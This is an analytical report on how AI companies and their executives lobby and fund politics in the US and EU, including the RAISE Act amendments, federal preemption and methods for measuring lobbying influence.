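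### Brockman, OpenAI and Leading the Future

Greg Brockman has become the standard example of a gap between public statements on AI safety and political donations. In September 2026, he was one of six technology executives who signed the White House's voluntary agreement on AI safety, which commits their companies to work with independent auditors. OpenAI has also argued for durable safeguards using his idea of a "defenders window", which it describes as a limited period in which AI can help defenders secure critical systems before attackers have similar tools. But Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future.

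Rozen reported the contrast in October under a headline about Brockman urging safeguards, but the article describes him signing the voluntary agreement, which imposes no legal duties. Signing such an agreement is consistent with opposing binding rules. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", but he did not name a provision there either.

Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group formed to counter Leading the Future, told Rozen that some industry leaders pay "lip service to regulation" while their super PAC opposes candidates who support it. Leading the Future replied that it wants candidates who will advance a national framework. The filings give Blaettler's criticism some support, since the network spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote a state AI safety law.

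The table should list OpenAI in its own rows. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that Brockman's support for the group is personal, that the company does not direct the group's activities, and that no outside political group represents its views. If this is true, OpenAI's support for mandatory rules conflicts with its president's donation but not with any spending by the company. Filings cannot confirm the company's account, because they list a donor's employer without showing whether the employer had a say in the donation.

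Sorting donors by employer would also be misleading here. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. A total for "OpenAI staff and executives" would combine their money with the Brockmans' donations, which are more than 100 times as large and support the opposing side. The employees' gifts pass the cost test better than most, since the employees paid to oppose a network backed by their company's president.

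The New York Times reported in September that the Brockmans had backed out of a pledge to give Leading the Future another $25 million. This could be the best evidence that their views changed, or it could only reflect disappointment with the group's results. Election records do not show the decision because they do not include gifts that were never made.

### What happens after a company funds a non-profit

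*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether corporate donations affect what non-profits tell regulators. The study started with 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 and identified their charitable foundations, which must report grants above $5,000 to the tax authorities. It then matched these grants to comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016, including comments from about 11,000 non-profits that at least one of the foundations had funded.

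Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and non-profit with itself over time, to see whether the two were more likely to comment on the same rule in the year of a grant, or the year after, than in other years. Simply comparing funded pairs with unfunded ones would mislead, because companies give to non-profits in their own field. A drug company and a health charity it funds will often comment on the same rules even if the money changes nothing.

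| Question | Result with a recent grant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do both comment on the same rule? | 76% more likely, or 46% with stricter controls | The starting rate is very low |
| Are their comments more similar? | Closer by 3% to 7% of a standard deviation | Several of the estimates are only weakly significant |
| Is the agency's explanation of the final rule closer to the company's comment? | Closer by 16% of a standard deviation | The text compared is the explanation, not the rule |
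| Does the agency cite the company more? | 33% more often | The sample covers only agencies that usually name commenters |

In an average year, a given company and non-profit had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule, a figure that includes many pairs with nothing in common. A recent grant added 0.133 percentage points, which is the 76% increase, or about one extra shared rule for every 750 pairs with a recent grant. When the team compared different pairs, rather than the same pair over time, those with a recent grant were 1.167 percentage points more likely than others to comment on the same rule. Nearly nine-tenths of that gap reflects which companies fund which non-profits, and about a tenth is linked to the timing of the grant.

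The timing is still the most convincing part of the study. With the strictest controls, a grant made the year after the comments was not linked to commenting on the same rule. If shared interests were the whole explanation, later grants should have predicted commenting about as well as earlier ones.

The team scored the similarity of comments much as Suresh and colleagues did, but from the words each comment used, with more weight on rarer ones. They also measured how negative each comment was, in case similar wording hid opposite opinions. Grants had no systematic link with the gap in tone between a company's comment and a non-profit's. This makes it unlikely that companies were funding their critics, although it does not show that the two sides' opinions moved closer. The results on wording are also less secure than those on commenting, because neither recent nor future grants had a generally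 significant effect on similarity when the team put both in the same analysis.

Bertrand and colleagues give two explanations for why a non-profit's comments resemble those of a company that funds it. In the "comments-for-sale" version, the non-profit changes what it says in return for money. In the "facilitation" version, the company funds a group that already agrees with it, and the grant pays for the staff time to write a comment. They cannot fully separate the two, but they consider perfectly targeted gifts less likely because similarity rises even within narrow groups of industries, non-profits and agencies.

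Their case studies include examples of each version. The Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from a power company and filed comments copied from the company's lobbying materials. The conference's director later said that the group had to support the utilities' position if it wanted the money. By contrast, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works for affordable housing, a year before both objected to a rule on mortgage lending. Greenlining's concern that large down payments would shut out first-time buyers fits its mission, and the authors do not allege any deception.

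Even facilitation can mislead a regulator. An official who receives matching comments from a bank and a housing charity may treat them as independent opinions, not knowing that the bank helped pay for the second. The charity's decision to comment at all is then less informative than it looks.

The study cannot show that companies changed the rules, because the team compared comments with the agency's discussion of them, not with the legal text. The team accounted for reported lobbying of the same agency, but companies may also have used other channels. When the team included all agencies, not only those that usually name commenters, the citation estimates were much smaller and some were not statistically significant.

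None of these results is specific to AI, and the data end before the first large AI dockets. The data also exclude gifts that companies or executives make directly rather than through a corporate foundation, and these gifts may matter more for young AI companies. An AI version of this research would match foundations' tax returns to the dockets that Tran and colleagues collected, and score the requests in each pair of comments instead of relying on similar wording.

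*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of giving by large companies' foundations may be politically motivated, an amount equal to 35% of what the companies spend on federal lobbying. The estimate covers corporate giving as a whole, so a researcher cannot use it to label any one grant as political.

### Whether safety language deflects oversight

Yew and Judge argue that companies can use safety methods to resist regulation. Some methods help a company avoid existing law. For example, Google told the EU in 2021 that privacy technology that hides the underlying data from developers would make it hard to show compliance with the draft AI Act's dataset rules. Others help shape future law by steering regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

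The main example is testing. Companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability, but they also describe the science of testing as too new for detailed laws. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic called this newness "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The industry then funds research to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more credible and binding law less urgent.

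Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, citing its importance for innovation. The final act exempts some open-source software, though not high-risk systems. The similarity between the request and the exemption does not show that Google caused it.

Yew and Judge rely on company documents and laws, which can show that a safety argument accompanied a request for weaker rules. They do not test whether legislators would have acted differently without that argument, nor do they claim that the safety methods are ineffective or that the companies are necessarily insincere. The argument about testing could also be correct, since a law that locks in poor tests might do harm.

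Later events partly support the companies. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year, whereas it would probably have opposed binding rules again if it had used the state of the science only as an excuse. OpenAI moved from stressing the need for better science in 2023 to supporting mandatory rules in 2026. People at the companies have also spent their own money to support stricter rules.

Sceptics can reply that the companies supported the laws that were cheaper to comply with. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, while SB 53 relies mainly on published safety frameworks, and Anthropic already had one. Public concern about AI had also grown, so supporting moderate rules may have been the best way to prevent stricter ones. But if both supporting and opposing a law count as self-interest, no position could be evidence of sincerity. Sceptics should therefore name in advance a provision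 that a self-interested company would refuse to support, such as a duty to delay its own models.

Campaign Legal Center argues that a small group of donors can drown out other views, including those of academics, technology experts and the people AI will affect. This could happen even if every donor were sincere. Workers who fear for their jobs, for instance, may see two well-funded networks argue over preemption while neither campaigns on job losses. Measuring this effect requires comparing the subjects that funded groups raise with those that unfunded groups raise.

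### What disclosure records can establish about motive

Disclosure records can show that an actor had a stake in a provision, when a funder paid, and what the recipient later asked for. They can also disprove some claims about motive. If a non-profit says it is independent of the industry but its tax returns show a grant from a developer a month before it submitted a comment, its claim is false or needs qualifying. The records cannot show what a funder or recipient believed. They can support the finding that a group is "funded mainly by AI investors", but inferring that it is "acting for AI investors" requires more evidence.

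The strongest evidence in Bertrand and colleagues' case studies came from leaks, court cases and journalists. The Mobil Foundation's leaked 1994 budget includes a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil" for most of its grants. The entry for a Harvard research centre noted the centre's influence on clean air legislation and said it was expected to play a part in future environmental rules. Companies don't have to explain their grants this way in any public filing. Even the Mobil document shows only what the funder hoped to gain, and the Harvard researchers may have reached the same conclusions without the money.

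## Testing whether lobbying changed the law

To test whether lobbying changed a law, researchers have to estimate what the law would have been without the lobbying. The three main methods are preference attainment, text comparison and causal designs. They can lead to different conclusions about the same law, but all three work better than comparing spending with legislative outcomes.

### Why spending is a poor guide to influence

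Companies lobby hardest where they have the most to lose, which can make effective lobbying look useless. Suppose legislators introduce 20 strict AI bills, each with a 50% chance of passing, and 80 mild ones, each with a 10% chance. Companies spend all their lobbying money opposing the strict bills, which lowers each one's chance to 40%. On average, eight strict bills then pass instead of ten, along with eight mild ones. A simple comparison would suggest that industry opposition helps a bill, because the bills companies fought passed at four times the rate of the others.

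Lobbyists also spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, because allies are the most likely to use the arguments and draft amendments that lobbyists supply. If a company mostly met senators who later voted its way, the meetings may not have changed any votes. They may still have persuaded a friendly senator to spend time on the company's amendment, for example, but counting votes would miss that.

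Lobbying by opposing groups can cancel out. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) found that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* (Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues) attributes this largely to the mix of groups on each side, since rich and poor organisations usually worked for the same outcome. Money may still matter. If two camps each spend $10 million and the law stays the same, spending cannot explain who won, but a camp that had spent nothing might have lost badly.

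Lobbying can also succeed by preventing a law. About 60% of the campaigns that Baumgartner and colleagues followed did not change policy, which they link to a strong bias in Washington towards the status quo. If no new AI law passes, a company that wanted none has completely succeeded, even though groups that wanted one have failed.

### Preference attainment and its starting point

Preference attainment is the distance between an actor's preferred position and the starting point, minus the distance between that position and the final outcome. In the earlier example, the proposed AI law has a strictness of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the final law has a strictness of 50. A firm wants 20 and a civil society group wants 100.

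| | Firm (wants 20) | Civil society group (wants 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the outcome (50) | 30 | 50 |
| Distance from the proposal (80) | 60 | 20 |
| Attainment, measured from the proposal | +30 | −30 |
| Distance from no law (0) | 20 | 100 |
| Attainment, measured from no law | −10 | +50 |

The firm won if the law is compared with the proposal, but if it is compared with having no law, the group won and the firm is slightly worse off. The proposal is the right starting point for studying how negotiations changed the bill, while having no law is the right one for studying who benefits from the law. In *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, Dür and Marshall confirm with simulations and real data that the choice of starting point changes findings about who succeeds.

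*Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015), the largest application to EU law, uses as its baseline the policy that would have applied if the institutions had not agreed on anything. It draws on 95 interviews with Commission officials about 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010. The officials placed the positions of 1,043 companies, associations and other lobbying actors, along with the final outcomes, on scales from 0 to 100 for 112 disputed issues. To check the officials' memories, two coders scored 251 of the positions from written consultation responses. Their scores agreed closely with the officials' placements (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

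Relative to having no law, business actors lost an average of 1.8 points and citizen groups gained 25.2. About 39% of business actors ended up better off and 44% worse off, compared with 65% and 12% of citizen groups. These results depend on the starting point. The median positions were 27 for business, 50 for the outcome, 70 for the Commission and 100 for citizen groups. Measured from the Commission's position instead, the median business actor would have gained 20 points and the median citizen group would have lost 20.

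Business gained 9.6 points where interest groups disagreed little and lost 8.7 where they disagreed a lot. It gained 23.6 points where the Parliament only had to be consulted and lost 2.6 where the Parliament shared the power to legislate. Neither of the conditions that helped business applied to the AI Act, since interest groups disagreed a lot about it and the Parliament shared the power to legislate. Dür and colleagues stress that they measured success, which can come from luck as well as influence, and that their study starts only once the Commission has proposed a law. Their results therefore leave out anything business kept off the agenda.

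A proposal can also be a misleading starting point if officials expect to retreat from it. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* cites the researcher Stuart Shapiro's suggestion that US agencies may "over-propose" rules so that they can appear responsive. If an agency that wants a strictness of 50 proposes 80 and then settles at 50, the rule moves 30 points toward a firm that wants 20, even if the firm had no influence.

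Large organisations may also get what they want without lobbying for it. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) reports a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, in which larger organisations felt they achieved more of their goals even when they lobbied little. These are the leaders' own impressions, but they suggest that a company's attainment score can include favourable treatment that lobbying did not produce.

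Some provisions also matter more than others. Dür gives the example of a group that succeeds on 20% of issues, which looks weak unless those are the issues it cares about most. An AI developer that loses on nine reporting duties but gets liability for harm removed may consider the bill a success. Researchers can account for this by asking each actor to rank its requests before the outcome is known, or by inferring the ranking from how much space each request gets in its submissions.

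### Text comparison and New York's RAISE Act

Text comparison traces when wording entered a law and who proposed it first. The researcher collects every version of the bill and any letter, comment or draft that suggests wording, then splits them all into provisions. Finally, they list each change between versions in a table, along with who had asked for it beforehand.

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models, is a good test case because it changed so much after the legislature passed it. The legislature approved it on June 12, 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that New York governors can use this time to negotiate "chapter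 amendments", which are changes agreed with the sponsors and legislative leaders.

The New York politics magazine City & State (2025) reported that Hochul opened the negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the talks stalled because the governor treated her proposal as a best offer and legislators refused to weaken the bill that much. Legislative leaders eventually won a handful of changes that strengthened her version.

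| Date | Step | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | Legislature passes the bill | Penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations |
| December 2025 | Governor makes her counterproposal | Nearly the same wording as SB 53 |
| December 19, 2025 | Governor signs the bill | Amendments agreed, but not yet enacted |
| January 6, 2026 | Legislators introduce the amending bill, S8828 | Largely aligns the act with SB 53 |
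| March 27, 2026 | Governor signs S8828 | Penalties of up to $1 million and $3 million, fewer developers covered, enforcement from January 1, 2027 |

Comparing the RAISE Act that passed in June with the version Hochul signed in December would miss the later amendments. She signed the bill after legislators had agreed to amend it in the next session, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains. The changes are in S8828, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. S8828 became law three months after she signed the original bill, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

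The two accounts of who won use different baselines. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, called the law a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). He was comparing it with having no law, while the safety advocates who said the amendments considerably watered down the act were comparing it with the June text. An opponent that wanted no penalties got them cut by 90% from the June text, but it still faces fines that did not exist before the law.

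Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that both laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical incidents. This resemblance shows where the RAISE Act's wording came from, but there are at least four plausible explanations for why Hochul chose it.

Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, links the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul gave a different reason in her approval message, writing that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She may also have wanted developers to face the same rules in both states. Eight days before she signed, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which made a law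 that closely followed an existing one safer to defend.

Dates can help distinguish these explanations. If companies' letters asked for alignment with California before Hochul's counterproposal, the case for industry influence is stronger. If the counterproposal came before Trump's order, the order cannot explain her opening position, though it could explain why legislators accepted much of it. Most of Leading the Future's spending against Alex Bores, the act's other sponsor, came after the December agreement, so it cannot explain the amendments.

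Companies may also have influenced the New York law through California's SB 53. City & State reports that SB 53 had changed significantly at the request of wealthy AI developers. If so, Hochul brought those concessions to New York when she used SB 53 as her base. Researchers who looked only at lobbying in Albany would attribute the wording to California's legislature and miss the companies' influence on it.

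A similarity score also needs a baseline. Both laws followed California's vetoed SB 1047 and cover the same subject, so the June text probably already overlapped somewhat with SB 53. If 40% of the June text's provisions match SB 53 and 80% of the amended act's do, the rewrite accounts for 40 of the 80 percentage points.

Software that scores text similarity can also miss the most important changes. For example, a bill might say, "A large developer that violates this section is liable for a civil penalty of up to $10 million." Changing "$10" to "$1" leaves 17 of the 18 words intact, or 94%, but cuts the maximum penalty by 90%. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used text similarity to sort changes in environmental rules into editorial and substantive ones. When they checked the results by hand, they found that the software could not reliably tell the two apart.

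### What comments change in federal rules

Researchers have compared texts most thoroughly for agency rules, where they can match the proposed rule, the public comments and the final rule. Early studies found little evidence of disproportionate business influence, according to Tran and colleagues. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee then reported in 2006 that business commenters, but not other commenters, influenced the content of final rules.

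Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. How often an agency mentions a company is therefore a poor measure of the company's influence.

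Love's result is consistent with the Yackees'. Suppose an agency cites 90 comments from businesses and changes the rule after 27 of them, and cites 30 comments from others and changes it after 12. About two-thirds of the cited comments lead to no change, and the agency rejects a larger share of the business comments (70%) than of the others (60%). But businesses still get more than twice as many changes, because the agency cited three times as many of their comments.

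Even a change that follows a comment may have other causes, since agencies revise proposed rules heavily anyway. In a comparison of hundreds of proposed rules with their final versions, posted at the Yale Journal on Regulation, only about a third of the individual obligations survived unchanged, and most disappeared entirely.

To measure how much comments affect rules, Fan and Yao split 29 proposed rules from the Environmental Protection Agency into 12,243 separate obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions limit, and matched comments to the obligations they addressed. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. If the agency would have revised the first group at the same 51.5% rate without that many comments, about three-quarters of the revisions in that group would have happened anyway.

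Commenters may not have caused the remaining quarter either. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the link between comments and revisions was weaker and could have been due to chance. Rules that attract many comments may simply be the ones agencies rework most. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference. The agency revised 68.3% of the obligations that had at least one supporter and 62.3% of those with at least one opponent.

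These results come from environmental rules, and no comparable study covers AI. Such a study would need binding rules with both a draft and a final text, and few AI dockets have produced them.

### Causal designs

A causal design estimates how bills would have fared with a different amount of lobbying, either by comparing similar bills that were lobbied to different degrees or by using an outside event that changed the lobbying but not the bills. Suppose a trade association merges with another for reasons unrelated to AI and gains offices in ten states. In those states, the share of AI bills that pass falls from 20% to 15%, while in similar states without new offices it rises from 20% to 25%. Comparing only the ten states before and after the merger would suggest that the offices lowered the pass rate by 5 points. Accounting for the rise in the other states brings the estimate to 10 points.

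This design needs many bills. With 40 bills in each group each year, the margin of error would be about 25 points either way, so the 10-point effect could easily be chance. Cutting the margin to 10 points would take about 240 bills in each group each year. State legislatures introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, so such a study may be possible if the bills are similar enough to compare.

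When no outside event is available, economists can model the decisions that lobbyists make. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied all 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. Kang counted policies instead of bills because provisions move between bills. A tax credit for solar energy, for example, failed in an energy bill and then passed in the financial industry bailout. Kang tracked each policy with software that compared the wording of bill sections.

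Lobbying reports do not show what a company spent on each policy. Kang solved this by assuming that each industry coalition spends on a policy until another dollar would bring in less than a dollar of expected benefit. The model then estimates how likely each policy was to pass with and without the lobbying.

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Average change in a policy's chance of passing | 0.05 percentage points |
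| Change that one coalition could buy for $3 million or more, if nobody else lobbied | 1.2 percentage points |
| Share of the effect that opposing coalitions cancelled out | 20% |
| Average return on lobbying spending | 137% to 152% |

Lobbying can bring large returns even when its effect is tiny, because the policies are worth more than $500 million on average to a single coalition. Changing the chance of passage by 1.2 percentage points on a $500 million policy is worth $6 million, twice the $3 million spent on lobbying. Lobbying can therefore be profitable for companies even though it rarely decides whether a policy passes.

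The 0.05 figure also misses some of the most important lobbying. Kang cautions in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015) that lobbyists may shape which policies Congress considers at all, or deter legislators from raising certain policies. The model also leaves out environmental groups because they were not major energy lobbyists. Leaving advocacy groups out of a similar model of AI lobbying would be harder to justify.

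Averages can also hide a large effect on one bill. Meng and Rode studied the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which failed in 2010 (*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, 2019). During the debate, people could bet on whether the bill would pass. To identify which companies expected to gain or lose from it, Meng and Rode checked whose share prices rose or fell when the odds improved (emLab, *Political lobbying and climate policy*). They then compared these stakes with lobbying records.

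EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* estimates that lobbying lowered the Waxman–Markey bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. Companies that expected to gain from the bill spent more on lobbying, but those that expected to lose lobbied more effectively.

Meng and Rode's estimate is about 260 times Kang's average, but both could be right. Kang averaged over hundreds of policies, most of which failed in committee regardless of lobbying spending, while Meng and Rode studied one prominent bill that had a real chance of passing. Both results depend on models of how companies behave, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

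### Federal preemption under each method

Preemption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Bloomberg Government reported that Trump's allies in Congress used that year's tax and spending bill to propose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Senate Republicans objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national framework. In 2026, legislators drafted the three-year preemption bill in the House and the Senate bill that pairs preemption with a duty of care. Congress had passed neither by early December.

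To measure preference attainment, a researcher could use a scale on which 0 means states are free to regulate AI and 100 means a ten-year ban on enforcing their AI laws. Suppose a company wants 100 and an advocacy group wants 0. The order cannot cancel state laws by itself but exposes them to lawsuits, so the researcher might place it at 20. That score is a judgement, and court rulings could raise or lower it.

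| Starting point | Outcome | Company | Advocacy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The House's ten-year ban (100) | Senate vote (0) | −100 | +100 |
| No federal limit on states (0) | Senate vote (0) | 0 | 0 |
| No federal limit on states (0) | Executive order (20) | +20 | −20 |

The company's result can be measured as a total defeat, no change or a modest gain, depending on the dates and the starting point. The 2026 drafts would need a second scale because, under the Senate draft, a company could gain on preemption and lose on the duty of care.

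The 99 to 1 vote is also a poor measure of senators' positions on preemption. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees technology, voted with the majority, but Bloomberg Government reported that by the end of the year he was writing a bill to prevent "burdensome" state rules. Many of the 99 were rejecting this provision in this bill, so scoring them all as opponents of preemption would be wrong.

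Text comparison can show little about the July deletion, which left no wording to trace. It is more useful for the order. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all asked for some form of preemption in their March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, before the House passed its ban and nine months before the order. The researcher would look for distinctive phrases from those comments in the ban, the order and the 2026 drafts. A match would show that officials used the companies' wording, but the administration already wanted lighter regulation, and a match alone cannot establish capture, as Carpenter warned.

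A causal design is hard to use here because there was only one vote and no similar Congress without the lobbying for comparison. Meng and Rode's method would need a betting market on preemption with enough trading, and it would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares in 2025. Estimates from Kang's model would probably show that lobbying barely changed the chance of a ban. The model would also explain why companies kept trying after a 99 to 1 defeat. If preemption were worth $10 billion to the industry, raising its chance of passing by one percentage point would be worth $100 million, more than the almost $92 million that outside firms earned from all AI-related lobbying in the first three quarters of 2025.

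| Method | Likely conclusion about industry lobbying | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preference attainment from the House bill to the Senate vote | It failed | Counts the loss of a provision that had never been law |
| Preference attainment from early 2025 to the order | It partly succeeded | Credits the companies with anything that moved their way |
| Text comparison | Open until someone matches the wording; little to find in July | Needs surviving text and a dated request |
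| Causal design | A small effect, with wide uncertainty | Needs many similar cases, and preemption offers one |

The evidence on access fits the order better than the vote, but it is easy to read too much into. On December 10, the day before Trump signed the order, he discussed AI at the White House with technology executives and Bruce Mehlman, a lobbyist whose clients include IBM and Andreessen Horowitz, Bloomberg Government reported. That meeting probably came too late to shape the order. Earlier meetings would be better evidence, but many may have left no public record. Dür observes that tracing events step by step tends to understate influence, because evidence is missing, while preference attainment tends to overstate it. He recommends combining the two methods. For preemption, that would mean looking for dated contacts that could explain each change attributed to industry on the basis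 of attainment scores.

None of these tests would detect an effect outside Washington. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's weaker 2026 AI law, described it partly as a response to the Trump administration. If companies' lobbying helped produce the executive order, and the order helped persuade Colorado to weaken its law, then the lobbying changed a state law even though Congress never passed preemption. A researcher could test this by comparing states that had AI laws the Justice Department was likely to challenge with states without such laws, and checking whether the first group weakened their laws more after December 2025.

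## Comparing US and EU findings

Companies such as Meta and Microsoft lobby on AI law in both Washington and Brussels. Press reports often quote figures from the two cities side by side, though most of those figures measure different things. A fair comparison of spending is possible for a few companies, but only as a range.

### What each system records

| | United States (federal) | European Union |
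|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes, above thresholds for time and money | No, but lobbyists must register before meeting a commissioner |
| Money | One total per client each quarter, to the nearest $10,000 | One range per company each year, with a top range of €10 million or more |
| Issues | Free text each quarter, including bill numbers | A list of the laws and policies the organisation follows |
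| Positions | None in lobbying reports; some in testimony and comments | None in the register; some in consultation responses |
| Meetings | No list; reports name only the chamber or agency | Commission and Parliament lists; none for national ministers |
| Election spending | Detailed federal filings | Mainly a matter for national rules |
| Penalties | Fines of up to $200,000, and prison for corrupt violations | No fines; loss of registration and access |

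The voluntary EU register covers more kinds of activity than the US reports. Microsoft's declared EU costs include white papers, blogs, conferences and sponsorships, according to LobbyFacts' copy of its register entry, *Microsoft Corporation*. US law exempts material aimed at the public. But the EU figure leaves out lobbying of national governments, which Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple also use to influence Brussels, according to *Silicon Ireland* (Kergueno, 2019). Some of that spending appears in national registers. For example, Meta declared about €1.28 million in Germany for 2022 (Bundestag, *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, 2024).

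The US and the EU both rarely use their penalties against lobbyists. US officials reported no civil or criminal action against lobbyists in 2025 to government auditors. In February 2024, the European Parliament barred Amazon's lobbyists, 14 of whom held access badges, after disputes that included the company's refusal to let members visit its German and Polish warehouses. Brussels Signal (2024) quotes law professor Alberto Alemanno as saying that only Monsanto had received the same treatment, in 2017.

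That ban did not concern false figures, but Amazon separately raised its declared EU lobbying costs from €2.75 million to €5 million after campaign groups complained, according to *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M* (Kroet, 2024). The article gives the increase as 45%, but it is 82%. The 45% is the share of the corrected total missing from the first entry.

The best-known EU and US totals are not directly comparable because they cover different kinds of lobbying spending. The EU figure of €151 million (about $177 million) covers the digital industry's lobbying on every subject. The US figure of almost $130 million covers the fees outside firms received for AI-related lobbying in Washington, from clients in any industry. Neither figure includes election spending. The two main AI networks raised about $119 million in traceable donations for the 2026 US midterms, and the EU's records contain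 no equivalent.

### Three companies in one year

It is better to compare one company at a time. The US figures below are Bloomberg's 2025 totals from the companies' federal reports. The EU figures come from the register as of May 2026, which LobbyControl used for its league table. The exchange rate of about $1.17 per euro is from Rojas (2026), *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*.

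| Company | US federal | EU | EU in dollars | US total divided by EU total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | €10 million or more | $11.7 million or more | At most 2.2 |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | €9–10 million | $10.5–11.7 million | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | €7–8 million | $8.2–9.4 million | 1.0 to 1.1 |

Meta and Amazon spent more on lobbying in Washington than in the EU, while Microsoft spent about the same in both. Meta's ratio of US to EU spending is a maximum because its EU range has no upper limit. If Meta spent €15 million in the EU, the ratio would be 1.5.

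The finding that Microsoft spends nearly the same amount in the US and the EU is the least secure. Its financial year runs from July to June, so its EU figure probably covers only half of 2025. A researcher can fix this by adding up the four US quarters that match the company's year. The EU's broader definition of lobbying is harder to correct for. If 25% of Microsoft's EU costs went on events and publications that a US report would exclude, the comparable EU figure would be about $6.2 million and the ratio of US to EU spending would rise to 1.5. Exchange rates matter less, since using the average 2025 rate of about $1.13 per euro would lower the EU figures by 4%.

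Google is a poor choice for comparing US and EU findings. The Tech Transparency Project found that Google lobbies through a subsidiary, which keeps its executives' lobbying out of its US reports. Published US totals also differ. Axios reports that Google spent $2.9 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and Issue One reports that Alphabet spent $5.3 million in the second, for a total of $8.2 million. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, puts Google's spending at about $6.5 million over the same six months. Other Alphabet companies, such as Waymo, may account for part of the difference.

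Cost per lobbyist depends even more on definitions, although it appears to avoid the differences in size. The table uses the lower end of each EU range and the same exchange rate.

| Company and place | Who counts as a lobbyist | Number | Annual cost per lobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, US | Everyone it paid to lobby, second quarter of 2026 | 86 | About $280,000 |
| Meta, EU | All declared staff | 41 | $257,000 |
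| Meta, EU | Staff who spent at least 25% of their time lobbying | 29 | $364,000 |
| Meta, EU | Full-time equivalents | 18.45 | $572,000 |
| Microsoft, US | Lobbyists who reported AI, 2025 | 63 | At most $149,000 |
| Microsoft, EU | All declared staff | 15 | $547,000 |
| Microsoft, EU | Full-time equivalents | 6.7 | $1.2 million |

Meta's EU lobbyists cost either 8% less than its US lobbyists or twice as much, depending on the unit. The middle EU row for Meta is the closest to the US definition of a lobbyist because it leaves out 12 people who spent only 10% of their time on lobbying, below the US threshold of 20%. Microsoft's US figure is a maximum because the company may have had other lobbyists who never reported lobbying on AI.

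The EU figures for spending per lobbyist divide a broad measure of costs by a narrow headcount. Microsoft's 15 lobbyists are all employees, but its declared costs also include trade association fees and €1.3 million to €1.8 million for five outside consultancies and law firms. US headcounts include outside lobbyists. Across the digital industry, €151 million divided by 890 full-time equivalents gives about €170,000 each, a sixth of Microsoft's figure. The gap probably reflects what Microsoft includes in its costs more than what it pays its staff.

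The dates do not match either. LobbyFacts' *Facebook ireland limited*, which reproduces Meta's entry, combines costs for 2023 with staff numbers for 2022, and Microsoft's entry ends in June 2024. The spending ratios are therefore worth publishing as ranges, while the cost per lobbyist mainly shows how the US and EU disclosure forms differ.

### Findings that appear on both sides

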